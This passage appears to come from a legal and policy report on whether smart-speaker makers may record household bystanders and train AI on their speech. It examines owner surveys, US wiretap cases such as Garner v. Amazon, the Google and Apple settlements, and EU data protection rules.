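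Many owners who disliked their recordings being used for advertising did not mind them being used to improve the product, and some who accepted a computer processing them objected to a person listening. One resident in Meng and colleagues' study said that feeding recordings to a machine was fine, but that a person listening would mean disclosing things to a stranger. A maker that trained without human review would answer one common objection but would have nobody to correct the transcripts.

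Replacing audio with text may help less than makers hope. When Malkin and colleagues repeated their questions but said the company would use only a transcript, owners' answers were largely the same. Apple uses transcripts but not audio by default, a distinction that mattered little to these owners. Participants in Frik and colleagues' experiment were more comfortable with interaction logs than with audio, but a log of someone's commands can reveal less than a full transcript of what they said.

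The 74% figure is weak support for training on bystanders' speech. Owners gave the answers, even for clips in which somebody else was speaking. "Improving" was also vague. Most owners took it to mean things like better models or recognition of more voices, but four expected it to be a cover for advertising. In 2019, improving an assistant mostly meant making it better at understanding commands. Google now also uses home activity to train generative models, which people who agreed to the earlier use did not necessarily agree to.

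Owners also stood to benefit from a better device, which gave them a reason to say yes that many bystanders lack. A plumber who spends an hour near someone else's speaker will get little from its next update. Several owners told the researchers that they kept their recordings because these helped the device understand them, and three users in Lau and colleagues' study defended data collection as necessary for a better assistant. One visitor in Edinburgh accepted improvement as a purpose only if it benefited their own experience.

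A person can object to being recorded and have no view on training, or the reverse. The partner who disliked the speaker in the living room would not have been satisfied by a promise to leave their voice out of the training data. A guest who cheerfully asks for a song is willing to use the speaker, but has said nothing about what happens to the recording afterwards. A researcher could find out what guests and workers think by adapting Malkin and colleagues' method to play willing participants the clips that contain their own voices, without the owner or employer present, and ask separately about storage, human review and training.

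### Whether worry predicts behaviour

Evidence from owners gives little support to the argument, which makers could raise, that people who minded would change their settings. When Malkin and colleagues offered owners a hypothetical chance to delete clips they had just heard, 45% wanted to delete at least one, though only about 8% had ever deleted a recording before.

Much of that gap exists because owners didn't know what they could do. Of the 116 owners, 51 knew that they could review their recordings, and 28 of those knew that they could also delete them. Nine of the 28, about a third, had deleted recordings. After taking part, 24% of the respondents said they planned to do something about their privacy because of what they had learned. The researchers did not check how many did.

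In the same survey, 28% of owners had at some point felt concerned about their speaker's privacy, but only 19% had done anything to protect themselves. Even if everyone who acted was worried, about a third of the worried owners did nothing. Similarly, none of the 17 users studied by Lau and colleagues reported avoiding the speaker for privacy reasons during the diary week. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the device. Some users distrusted the button, and others thought that walking over to press it defeated the purpose of a voice-controlled speaker.

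Worry was most strongly linked to behaviour in the decision to buy. All eight privacy-conscious non-users in that study had avoided speakers altogether. But the researchers had sought out people who had rejected the devices, so the study can't show how often worried shoppers buy one anyway.

Stated intentions need similar caution. In the 2019 survey, 78% of owners said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the assistant offered it. Yet by Amazon's count, hardly any customers used its former option to process requests at home. The two choices differ, and few Echo models offered local processing, but the gap is large enough that designers shouldn't rely on people to turn on protections they say they would use. Malkin and colleagues argued for deletion by default for this reason.

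Bystanders' behaviour is an even poorer guide to what they want. They usually can't open the settings, and complaining can harm their relationship with the owner. Saqib and colleagues describe research by Cobb and colleagues in which visitors wanted to know about data collection but hesitated to raise it with friends and relatives, in case it strained the relationship. A low opt-out rate therefore measures what owners did and misses guests who kept quiet to be polite and nannies who kept quiet because they needed the job.

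## Checking the law on recording conversations

A bystander who does not object to a smart speaker has not necessarily agreed to be recorded, and in the United States a court may have to decide whether they did. Federal and state wiretap laws restrict recording conversations, whatever happens to the recordings afterwards. The federal Wiretap Act also prohibits knowingly using an illegally intercepted conversation, so a device maker that trains on unlawful recordings could break the law both by recording and by training.

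For each type of recording, a designer can work through five questions:

1. Was it a private conversation?
2. Was the interception intentional?
3. Was the maker a party to the conversation?
4. Who agreed to the recording?
5. Which state's law applies?

As with the EDPB's classes of user, the answers can change within minutes for the same guest.

### One person's agreement or everyone's

Under federal law, a recording is generally legal if the person making it takes part in the conversation or one participant agreed beforehand. If a host has accepted terms saying that a smart speaker may start recording by mistake, and it does so while the host is talking to a guest, the manufacturer could argue that the host's agreement covers the guest's half of the conversation too. If the host leaves the room and two guests keep talking, nobody in the conversation has accepted the terms. The same is true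 when a nanny chats with a friend in front of a camera that records sound while the owner is at work.

Under the federal rule, one person's agreement is not enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Plaintiffs now use this exception against companies that train AI on conversations.

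About a dozen states go further and require everyone's consent, though lists differ because some states treat phone calls and in-person conversations differently. The best-known of these laws, Section 632 of the California Penal Code, prohibits anyone from intentionally using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. It covers people talking in the same room. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that a participant wants to keep it among those present, unless the parties should reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it.

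A guest who knows that a smart speaker answers to "Alexa" may still reasonably expect it to ignore a conversation about a divorce, though the maker could argue that anyone who sees the speaker should expect it to record. In California, the host's agreement would not be enough, because the guest is also a party to the conversation.

California law also lets people sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to National Law Review. If every false wake violated the law, the earlier average of 2.4 per device per month would mean damages of at least $12,000 a month for each device. Many would not, because they record silence, television or a fragment of a word. The possible damages are still large enough to give makers a reason to settle.

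### Garner v. Amazon

The most detailed American ruling on bystanders and smart speakers comes from the same lawsuit as the false-wake figures. Kaeli Garner and other Alexa users sued Amazon in June 2021. In May 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed registered users' wiretap claims because they had consented to the interception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). People who lived with a device someone else had registered could continue with their wiretap claims.

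In July 2025 the judge allowed the registrants to sue as a class under Washington's consumer protection law, but refused to certify a class of non-registrants. The non-registrants' claims raised some common questions, but too many others had to be answered separately for each person. The non-registrants kept the wiretap claims that the registrants had lost, but had to pursue them individually, which few people would do over a few seconds of audio.

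On March 31, 2026, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington also dismissed the named registrants' consumer protection claim. Judge Lasnik found that Amazon had told customers about false wakes and about using recordings to improve its services, which could mean any Amazon service, not only Alexa. He was willing to assume that Amazon had misled customers about deletion, and about its use of false wakes before 2019. But the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the disclosures, and none claimed to have tried to delete a recording.

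The judge had already ruled that Amazon doesn't violate the federal Wiretap Act when a non-registrant deliberately speaks to Alexa, because Amazon is a party to that exchange. He reached a similar result under Washington law because the device can only work by recording the request, so someone who uses it on purpose implicitly consents. He added that the location of the recording and its later storage or processing did not affect this consent. On that reasoning, Amazon may record a guest's request for a song, and rules other than Washington's wiretap law determine whether it may train AI on the recording.

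**Private conversations.** False wakes are different because the people in the room are talking to each other. Washington prohibits recording a "private conversation" with a device designed to record or transmit one. Amazon argued that an Echo isn't designed to record conversations unless they are meant for it. The judge rejected this because an Echo is designed to record speech and the law also covers accidental recordings.

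Amazon also argued that false wakes are too short or unintelligible to count as conversations. The judge saw some merit in this, because Washington's courts have excluded recordings that mainly contain unintelligible sounds, but he held that somebody would have to examine the recordings one by one. In the laboratory tests described earlier, typical false wakes lasted up to four seconds, which is long enough to record a remark like "she's leaving him" but could also capture only part of a sentence. A maker therefore can't assume that all short clips fall outside wiretap law.

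The federal law covers only intentional interception. Amazon tries to prevent false wakes, but it sold recording devices for people's homes knowing that about one recording in a hundred was a false wake. The judge left it to a trial to decide whether that makes the recordings intentional. If knowing the error rate is enough, a maker's measurements of false wakes could help plaintiffs prove intent. That would be a poor reason to stop measuring, since a maker that doesn't know its error rate can't reduce it.

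Amazon made several arguments that the unregistered plaintiffs had agreed, including that its terms bind "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". The judge held that people do not accept a contract just by using an appliance that someone else bought under it. An Echo requires no sign-in, and the plaintiffs were relying on wiretap laws rather than on any right under Amazon's terms.

Amazon then argued that two plaintiffs' spouses had registered devices on their behalf. The argument succeeded against Michael McNealy of New Hampshire. He and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together, she had permission to use his name and act for him when dealing with electronics, and he had asked her to set up particular functions. This made her his agent, so her acceptance of the terms bound him too.

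Lorlie Tesoriero of Washington was in a different position because her husband appears to have bought and set up the device himself, and nothing indicated that she had authorised the purchase. Amazon relied on her remark that she isn't technically minded and leaves such things to him. The judge held that this could, but need not, mean he had authority over all technical matters. Marriage alone did not make him her agent in Washington, although the order mentions an earlier case in which a district court read California law as making one spouse the other's agent automatically.

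Amazon also argued that Tesoriero had implicitly consented to false wakes. She knew that Alexa responded to its wake word, and had created a voice profile so that it would understand her accent better. The judge held that neither fact proved she knew, before the lawsuit, that Alexa could record conversations not meant for it. Amazon's online policies did not prove it either, because she had never had to read or accept them.

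From June 2021, however, Tesoriero knew about false wakes, because she was suing over them. She kept living with the device and using it, so the judge held that she had consented to later recordings. Her Washington claim can continue only for false wakes before the lawsuit.

Under this part of the ruling, someone who learns about false wakes may have to persuade a partner to remove the speaker, or move out, to avoid consenting under Washington law. The Edinburgh lawyer who disliked a partner's speaker predicted almost exactly this result, that leaving the device in place could pass for agreement. The same reasoning could be much harsher on a nanny who knows about the device but can't afford to quit, though the order doesn't deal with employees and a court might treat them differently. The order also concerns consent to recording, so it doesn't establish that Tesoriero agreed to training.

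**Which state's law.** Amazon's contracts applied Washington law to registrants, and Amazon wanted it to apply to everyone else too. For people without a contract, the judge instead applied the law of the place where the recording and the injury occurred, and gave weight to the interests of the state where the injured person lives. The plaintiffs were recorded at home, so for each of them these were the same state. The choice would be harder for a Texan recorded at a dinner in Maryland.

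The result for each unregistered plaintiff, and for the two who turned out to have registered a device, was:

| Plaintiff | State | Wiretap claims after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lorlie Tesoriero | Washington | State claim continues for false wakes before the lawsuit; federal claim also continues |
| Ricky Babani | Florida | State and federal claims continue for false wakes |
| Caron Watkins | Maryland | State and federal claims continue for false wakes |
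| Michael McNealy | New Hampshire | Dismissed because his wife had acted for him |
| Kaeli Garner | California | Dismissed because she had registered a device |
| Ronald Johnson | Pennsylvania | Dismissed because he had registered a device |

The Florida and Maryland results provide little evidence of how those states' laws treat false wakes. Amazon assumed that its arguments about Washington law would work there too, and did not analyse the two states' statutes separately. The judge held that this was not enough to end the claims before trial.

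In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to restore the consumer protection claim, arguing that he had ignored evidence about Amazon's disclosures. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, the latest development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. There seem to be no reports of a ruling on the request or of a trial of the three remaining plaintiffs' claims.

### Recordings that Garner did not settle

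Garner divides speech into requests and false wakes, which leaves out background conversation during a genuine request. Amazon is a party to the host's request, but it isn't obviously a party to a conversation between two guests nearby. The judge's reason for finding implied consent to requests doesn't apply to the guests, because they haven't spoken to the device. Amazon could reply that the device recorded them only because the host deliberately activated it, and that people talking near someone who is using a voice assistant should expect to be overheard. The order does not decide between these arguments.

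When a home camera records sound, there is less doubt that the recording was intentional, because the owner turned it on. The maker's best defence is usually that somebody in the room agreed to be recorded. That defence fails when the owner is out, and in a state that requires everyone in the conversation to consent, it is not enough even when the owner is at home.

A device maker often can't tell from the audio who was in the room, what each person knew, or which state's law protects a guest. It would need those facts to sort recordings by state and apply the one-party rule wherever possible. It is simpler to treat all household speech as subject to all-party consent, which would mean leaving false wakes and background conversations out of training unless everyone recorded had agreed.

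### The Google and Apple settlements

Google and Apple settled similar lawsuits before a trial could decide whether they had broken the law. The settlements show which bystanders could claim money, but not what recording is legal.

The case against Google began in July 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people when nobody had said its wake word, and that Google used the recordings to improve speech recognition and disclosed some to outside reviewers. Google denied wrongdoing. In December 2022 the court certified only a class of people who had bought Google's own devices, and refused to certify the proposed privacy class (*Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*, 2026).

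The settlement nevertheless pays two groups. The first is people who bought a Google-made device between May 2016 and March 2026. The second is Assistant users and members of their households whose communications Google recorded through a false wake or disclosed to an outside review company. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California defines a household as people "sharing a common abode". A partner or live-in nanny would count as a household member, but a dinner guest or a cleaner who goes home at night would not.

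Some guests might qualify another way. Anyone in the United States whose Google account was linked to a device that can run Assistant, such as an Android phone, counts as a user. The notice doesn't state that the false wake had to happen on the user's own device. Read literally, the notice could cover a guest with an Android phone whose voice the host's speaker recorded, but not another guest at the same table who uses an iPhone and has no Google device.

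Buyers also receive more. The fund pays claimants in proportion to their points. A buyer gets four points per device, for up to three devices, while a claim in the privacy group gets one point, however many conversations Google recorded. A person who bought three speakers can therefore receive twelve times as much as a partner whose voice those speakers recorded for years.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval to the $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56, and people in the privacy group about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million, plus $1 million in costs. The payments reflect the strength of the two groups' cases more than how much Google recorded of each person. The buyers had a certified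 class and a contract with Google, but the household members had neither.

The final approval order for Apple's $95 million settlement in *Lopez v. Apple Inc* limits the class to current and former owners or purchasers of a Siri device whose confidential or private communications reached Apple or third parties. A partner, child or guest who had never owned or bought such a device could not claim. Owners could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices.

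But Apple also agreed to permanently delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. This could help people the settlement didn't pay, because their voices may be in those recordings. The court approved the settlement in October 2025, and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* reports that an appeal was dismissed that November.

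### When a vendor can train on the conversation

In another group of lawsuits, whether a company may lawfully listen to a conversation depends partly on whether the company can use that conversation to train AI. The cases concern telephone calls and online meetings, but the argument could also apply to wearables and other devices that an owner deliberately uses to record people at home.

Section 631 of the California Penal Code prohibits outsiders from intercepting communications in transit, but exempts the participants. A company that supplies recording software to one participant will usually argue that it is only a tool, like that person's tape recorder. According to the law firm ZwillGen, judges have used two tests to decide whether this is true. Under the "extension test", the supplier is an outsider if it uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the "capability test",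 it is an outsider if it could do so, even if it doesn't.

In Ambriz v. Google, the plaintiffs had called businesses such as Verizon, whose customer service centre used Google software to process calls. The court dismissed their first complaint but allowed a new one. On February 10, 2025, it let the case continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own benefit. The court applied the capability test, under which it doesn't matter whether the supplier actually used the data (Goodwin, 2025). The February decision seems to be the latest reported ruling on the question in Ambriz.

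In August 2025, another judge in the same district adopted the capability test in a case against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant took orders for Domino's (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). The customer spoke directly to the AI but had called Domino's. A person who says "Alexa" is addressing Amazon's own product, so Amazon has a better argument than ConverseNow did that it is a party to the conversation.

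The Otter.ai litigation is closer to a household bystander's situation. Otter makes software that joins online meetings, records them and writes a transcript. Justin Brewer, the lead plaintiff, had no Otter account, but another participant's software recorded him. Otter argued that it only acted for its customer. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap claims continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that this allegation supported treating Otter as a third-party eavesdropper.

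The plaintiffs also got past the federal one-party rule, at least for now. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that the judge found it plausible that Otter had recorded them for a wrongful purpose, so the account holder's agreement might not protect the company. O'Connell adds that Otter tells customers in its terms to get any necessary permissions. Google similarly asks owners of its home devices to discuss its disclosures with guests. Such terms may help a maker blame its customer, but they don't show that the guest agreed.

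A newer lawsuit, Chamberlain v. Granola, concerns meeting software that other participants can't see. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that Granola advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". The complaint alleges that, on some subscriptions, Granola trains on anonymised meetings unless the customer opts out. Someone without an account can't opt out. The lawsuit was filed only in July 2026, so these are still allegations.

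If a host wears a pendant that records and transcribes dinner, its maker would be in much the same position as Otter. The host has agreed but the guests may not have, and the maker might want to train on the recording. Section 631 would be hard to apply because the guests are not speaking over a network, but section 632 covers face-to-face conversations and requires the guests' consent. The outsider argument would matter more in deciding whether the maker is responsible along with the host.

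To avoid the argument, a maker could promise not to train on such recordings. That would help under the extension test but might not be enough under the capability test. The maker would be safer if it could not read the recordings at all, for example because they stayed on the owner's device or only the owner held the decryption key.

### How secure the outsider argument is

All these rulings came early in their cases, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and none found that a company had broken the law. Judges were "all over the map" on applying California's wiretap law to online privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026), and it may take an appeals court or new legislation to settle this.

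A federal court in Illinois took a more lenient view of training in January 2026. In Lisota v. Heartland Dental, a patient objected to a telephone platform's AI analysis of calls with a dental company. The court dismissed the federal claim because the analysis was part of the platform's ordinary business, and described refining the AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to the service, according to Inside Class Actions. This is a strong argument for companies that carry calls but a weaker one for makers of smart speakers, because the ordinary-business exception applies to communication providers, and people talking in the same room aren't using one.

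Plaintiffs in federal court must also show that they suffered a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the appeals court's decision in Popa v. Microsoft undermines lawsuits based only on what a company could do with data. The court found no concrete injury in routine tracking that collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. A judge dismissed Thele v. Google in July 2026 on similar grounds. The plaintiffs alleged that Gemini could read their messages but did not identify any personal information that it had read. They have since amended their complaint.

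Judge Lee did find a sufficient injury in the Otter case, where the plaintiffs alleged that the company had actually recorded and kept their conversations. A dinner guest may find it hard to allege the same, because any clip would be in the host's account and the guest may never learn that it exists.

### Germany and France

Secret recording is a crime in some American states, including California, and some other countries have no equivalent of the federal one-party rule. Section 201 of the German Criminal Code prohibits recording another person's privately spoken words without authority. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. Even a host who takes part in the conversation needs authority to record the guest, so the host's agreement to Amazon's terms would not be enough.

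The same section prohibits using an unlawful recording or making it available to a third party. Sending a secretly recorded dinner conversation to outside reviewers could therefore be a separate offence, and training on it might count as use. But the offence requires intent, which German courts can find when someone recognises a result as possible and accepts it. A prosecutor could point to a known false-wake rate, much as the plaintiffs do in Garner. The maker would answer that it tries to prevent false wakes, so it doesn't accept them. In most cases the authorities can prosecute only if the victim files a complaint, and a guest who doesn't know about the recording won't file one.

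Article 226-1 of the French Penal Code makes it a crime to deliberately record someone's private or confidential words without their consent, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. French law presumes consent if the recording takes place openly and the people concerned could have objected but did not. The maker of a visible speaker might argue that guests consented, but they may not have known it was recording. Tesoriero's knowledge and continued presence were enough for consent in Washington, but a French court would also have to consider whether a live-in maid who kept quiet in front of her employer's camera had really been able to object.

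## Checking data protection law before training

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a company that has lawfully recorded a conversation to answer a request needs a separate basis for training its models on the recording. A voice recording is personal data if someone could identify the speaker, for example from the voice, the words or the account that holds the clip. The older ePrivacy Directive also restricts taking information from a person's device.

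### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. If the maker of a voice assistant uses recordings to improve it, the EDPB treats the maker as the only controller for that purpose, even when some recordings come from another company's app. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank lets customers manage their accounts by voice. The bank is the controller for the banking service, but the maker becomes a controller too if it uses those customers' speech to improve its speech recognition.

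The owner also makes decisions, such as where to put a speaker and whether a camera records. The EU's Court of Justice divided responsibility in a comparable case, Fashion ID (2019). A clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent Facebook data about every visitor, including people without Facebook accounts. The court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, an owner could share responsibility for recording a guest, while the maker alone would be responsible for training.

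Most owners avoid even that responsibility, because the GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The leading case on this exemption is Ryneš (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor. Ryneš had installed a camera under his roof after attacks on his family and house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke a window, he gave the police footage that led them to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. The court read the exemption narrowly and held that it did not cover a camera filming even part of a public space, but said that the homeowner's interest in protecting his family and property could still justify the filming.

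A smart speaker in a kitchen probably falls within the household exemption, while a doorbell camera that records the pavement does not. Filming a nanny indoors is harder to classify, because the camera stays inside the home but monitors someone at work, and Ryneš did not involve an employee.

The maker cannot rely on the owner's exemption, because it covers only individuals. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. A maker that trains on home recordings also has its own commercial purpose. It therefore has its own duty to inform bystanders, even if its terms ask the owner to do so. The EDPB wants makers to inform registered, non-registered and accidental users by the time processing starts, but acknowledges that this could be especially difficult in practice.

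### Taking speech from the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive generally requires a company to get consent before storing information on a person's device or retrieving it from there. The EDPB applies this rule to smart speakers. The most relevant exception allows access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. If a guest asks for the weather, the maker can retrieve the question from the speaker without separate consent, but training is not part of what the guest requested.

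Applied to the kinds of speech described earlier, the EDPB's 2021 guidelines lead to these results:

| Speech | Using it to answer a request | Using it for training |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Allowed | Needs the owner's separate consent |
| Guest's request | Allowed | Not allowed, since the maker cannot attribute consent to the guest |
| Background talk during a request | Unnecessary, so the maker should filter it out where possible | The guidelines have no separate rule, but the speaker has not consented |
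| False wake | Nobody made a request | The maker should delete the recording |

The EDPB concludes that makers "should only process non-registered users data to execute their requests", because a maker has to attribute consent to a specific user. It does not suggest that the owner could consent for a guest. If a guest signed in with their own account, the maker could attribute consent to them, but they would then be a registered user. Google's promise not to train on the speech of unidentified guests comes close to the EDPB's position. The Amazon settings described earlier apply to the account, whoever is speaking.

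The guidelines contain two versions of the rule on false wakes. In the legal analysis, a maker that discovers an accidental recording must check that it has a legal basis for each purpose, and delete the recording if it does not. The EDPB doubts that an accidental activation could ever count as consent. Under a later recommendation, a maker that finds such a recording during review should delete it immediately and not use it for any purpose. Google's practice of using transcripts of accidental activations to reduce further mistakes would conflict with that recommendation, though under the legal analysis Google could at least argue that it had a legal basis.

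Makers can reasonably object that these recordings help prevent later false wakes. But they can also produce false wakes in test homes with willing participants, although this would cost more and might cover fewer accents and rooms.

The EDPB is less demanding about background voices, asking designers to "consider" technologies that filter out unnecessary data and record only the user's voice. A maker that examined such a filter and found it unworkable might satisfy the recommendation, but the GDPR would still require it to collect no more data than necessary. The EDPB also considers it very likely that a voice assistant needs a data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the maker must complete before processing begins. That assessment is a sensible place to record the choice of filter and the estimates of captured speech.

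The guidelines show how Europe's data protection authorities read the law, but do not bind courts. They also date from 2021, before makers began putting large generative models into home assistants. The EDPB recognised that it would need to revisit its analysis of device access if future assistants did more processing locally.

### Whether legitimate interest could replace consent

A maker that wants to train without asking anyone usually cannot rely on its contract with the owner, because in the EDPB's view people sign up for the existing service, not for improvements to it. The main alternative is *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that lets a company use personal data for its own purposes unless people's interests and rights outweigh those purposes.

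Before that test begins, the maker has to deal with the ePrivacy rule. It could argue that it lawfully took the audio from the device to answer a request, and that reusing the copy on its server involves no further access to the device. But the EDPB says a company cannot use a GDPR legal basis to lower the directive's protection, and warns that legitimate interest could undermine that protection in some cases. The warning appears in a passage about personalisation and does not directly address training, but the speech comes from the same device in both cases. The maker's argument is weakest for false wakes, because no request justified taking the audio.

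In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI training and noted that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* stresses that a company still cannot treat legitimate interest as the default. The company must pass three tests, which Mondaq summarises as identifying the interest, showing that the processing is necessary and balancing the interest against the effects on people.

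The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied these tests in the best-known case, which concerned Meta's plan to train its Llama models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults. A German consumer association applied for an injunction on May 12, 2025, and the court refused it on May 23. Meta started training four days later.

The first test is the easiest for a speaker maker to pass. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant. The consumer association argued that this interest did not justify the processing, but the court sided with Meta. Amazon or Google could claim a very similar interest.

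Necessity is harder to show. The Cologne court found that no less intrusive method would work equally well, because training required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. But a smart speaker maker can get a large dataset without guests' speech. Guests were the main speakers in very few of the clips in Malkin and colleagues' survey, so leaving them out would remove little data. Leaving out other household members would remove much more, and a system trained without them might understand them less well. However, they live with the device, so the maker has more opportunities to ask them for consent.

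The maker could also argue that it needs recordings of noisy kitchens full of people, but volunteers can supply those too. To pass this test, the maker would have to explain why the volunteers' recordings were not good enough.

The balancing test includes what people can reasonably expect. The Cologne court gave weight to the fact that Meta had told users about its plans in 2024 and that they could object. It also considered third parties, such as someone without an account who is named in a user's post. These people could neither make the post private nor object to the training. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the court still found Meta's interests stronger, because it considered the interference fairly minor given Meta's safeguards and thought any specific disadvantage unlikely.

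This part of the ruling helps speaker makers most because it shows that a court can accept training on data about people who never had a chance to refuse. But the posts were already public, so training on them exposed relatively little that was new. A guest talking about a divorce at dinner chose a much smaller audience. The guest also received no announcement from the maker and may not know that a recording exists. The court's reasons for treating the interference as minor therefore mostly do not apply to recordings made in a home.

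Pesch (2025) points out in *AI hot mess* that Meta's policies cover voice messages that a recipient uses Meta's AI to transcribe without the sender's knowledge. These messages are closer to household recordings than the public posts at issue in Cologne, because one person's use of a service gives the company another person's private speech, as with a smart speaker.

The right to object is also less useful to a guest than to a Facebook user. The GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, but a company may refuse a request if it shows it cannot identify the person. A guest could tell Amazon to stop using their voice, and Amazon could reply that it doesn't know which recordings contain it. Searching every account for the voice would require a voiceprint, which raises another legal problem.

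Lawyers disagree about how much weight the Cologne ruling deserves, even for public posts. Freshfields (2025) found it convincing and consistent with the EDPB's opinion. Pesch, a law professor, criticises the court for relying heavily on a one-page press release from the Irish data protection authority, issued the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the consumer association's side, told Pesch that the decision reversed the views the judges had expressed there. The judges conducted only the brief review usual in urgent cases, and the ruling does not bind other courts. A court in Schleswig dismissed a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency, so it did not decide whether the training was legal.

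Legitimate interest is therefore a plausible argument for training on owners' deliberate requests, if the maker can overcome the device-access rule. The argument is weak for recordings of guests and weaker for recordings triggered by false wakes.

Declaring the finished model anonymous would not excuse unlawful training, because the training itself uses personal data. The EDPB also treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice automatically fails this standard.

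### The proposed EU changes

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The main change for AI, summarised in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions.

The proposal has not become law. In May 2026 a draft in the Council, which represents the member states, had removed the provision on AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The member states' agreed position, announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the provision as a new Article 88bis on legitimate interest for AI.

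Parliament must now agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants deregulation so that European companies can use more data. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

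Commentators also disagree about what Article 88bis would do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming a legal basis that companies already use, with the balancing test intact and an explicit right to object. On that reading, a court would still have to weigh a guest's interests, and the differences between a public post and a dinner conversation would still matter. The privacy organisation noyb fears that companies would automatically win the balancing test, and warns in *AI* (2026) that the permission would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company. If noyb is right, having no account would no longer help a guest much in the balancing test.

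Under either reading, device makers would face an obstacle that a company training on web pages does not, because the Council kept Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. Its list of uses that need no consent includes providing a requested service, measuring audiences and keeping a device secure, but not training AI. Makers could argue more confidently that they may reuse recordings of genuine requests, but they would still lack permission to take recordings of false wakes from the device.

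Another change could affect companies that share training data with each other. Under the Council's text, data with direct identifiers removed would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people in it. Household recordings may not easily qualify, because voice recordings are especially challenging to anonymise, according to the EDPB.

A designer planning a product for 2027 should therefore work with the current rules. Even if negotiators agreed quickly, new rules would not apply immediately, and the Council's position could change during negotiations.

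### Sensitive conversations

The GDPR prohibits using certain kinds of personal data unless a specific exception applies. These kinds include information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, all of which come up in ordinary conversation at home. A maker that records a guest describing cancer treatment would need both a legal basis and an exception, such as the guest's explicit consent.

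One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. This can help a company training on public posts, but a guest who talks about an illness in a friend's kitchen has not made it public. According to Mondaq, the Cologne court allowed Meta to train on public posts even though they might include sensitive data, and acknowledged that they might also concern minors. Children's speech also raises questions about parental consent.

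The Court of Justice took a stricter approach in Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023). If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This is a serious problem for household audio, because a maker can't know what a guest will say before recording it.

The Council's proposal would relax this rule for sensitive data that remains in a training set incidentally. As Cornelißen explains, companies could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. A maker of home devices might then have to show that the cancer conversation remained in the training set by accident, although it had placed microphones where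 such conversations are common.

### Voiceprints

A recording and a voiceprint are legally different. The EDPB regards all voice data as biometric by nature, but the GDPR's stricter rules apply when a company uses it to identify a particular person. Training software to recognise words does not normally involve identifying anyone, but using software to tell whether the owner or a guest is speaking may.

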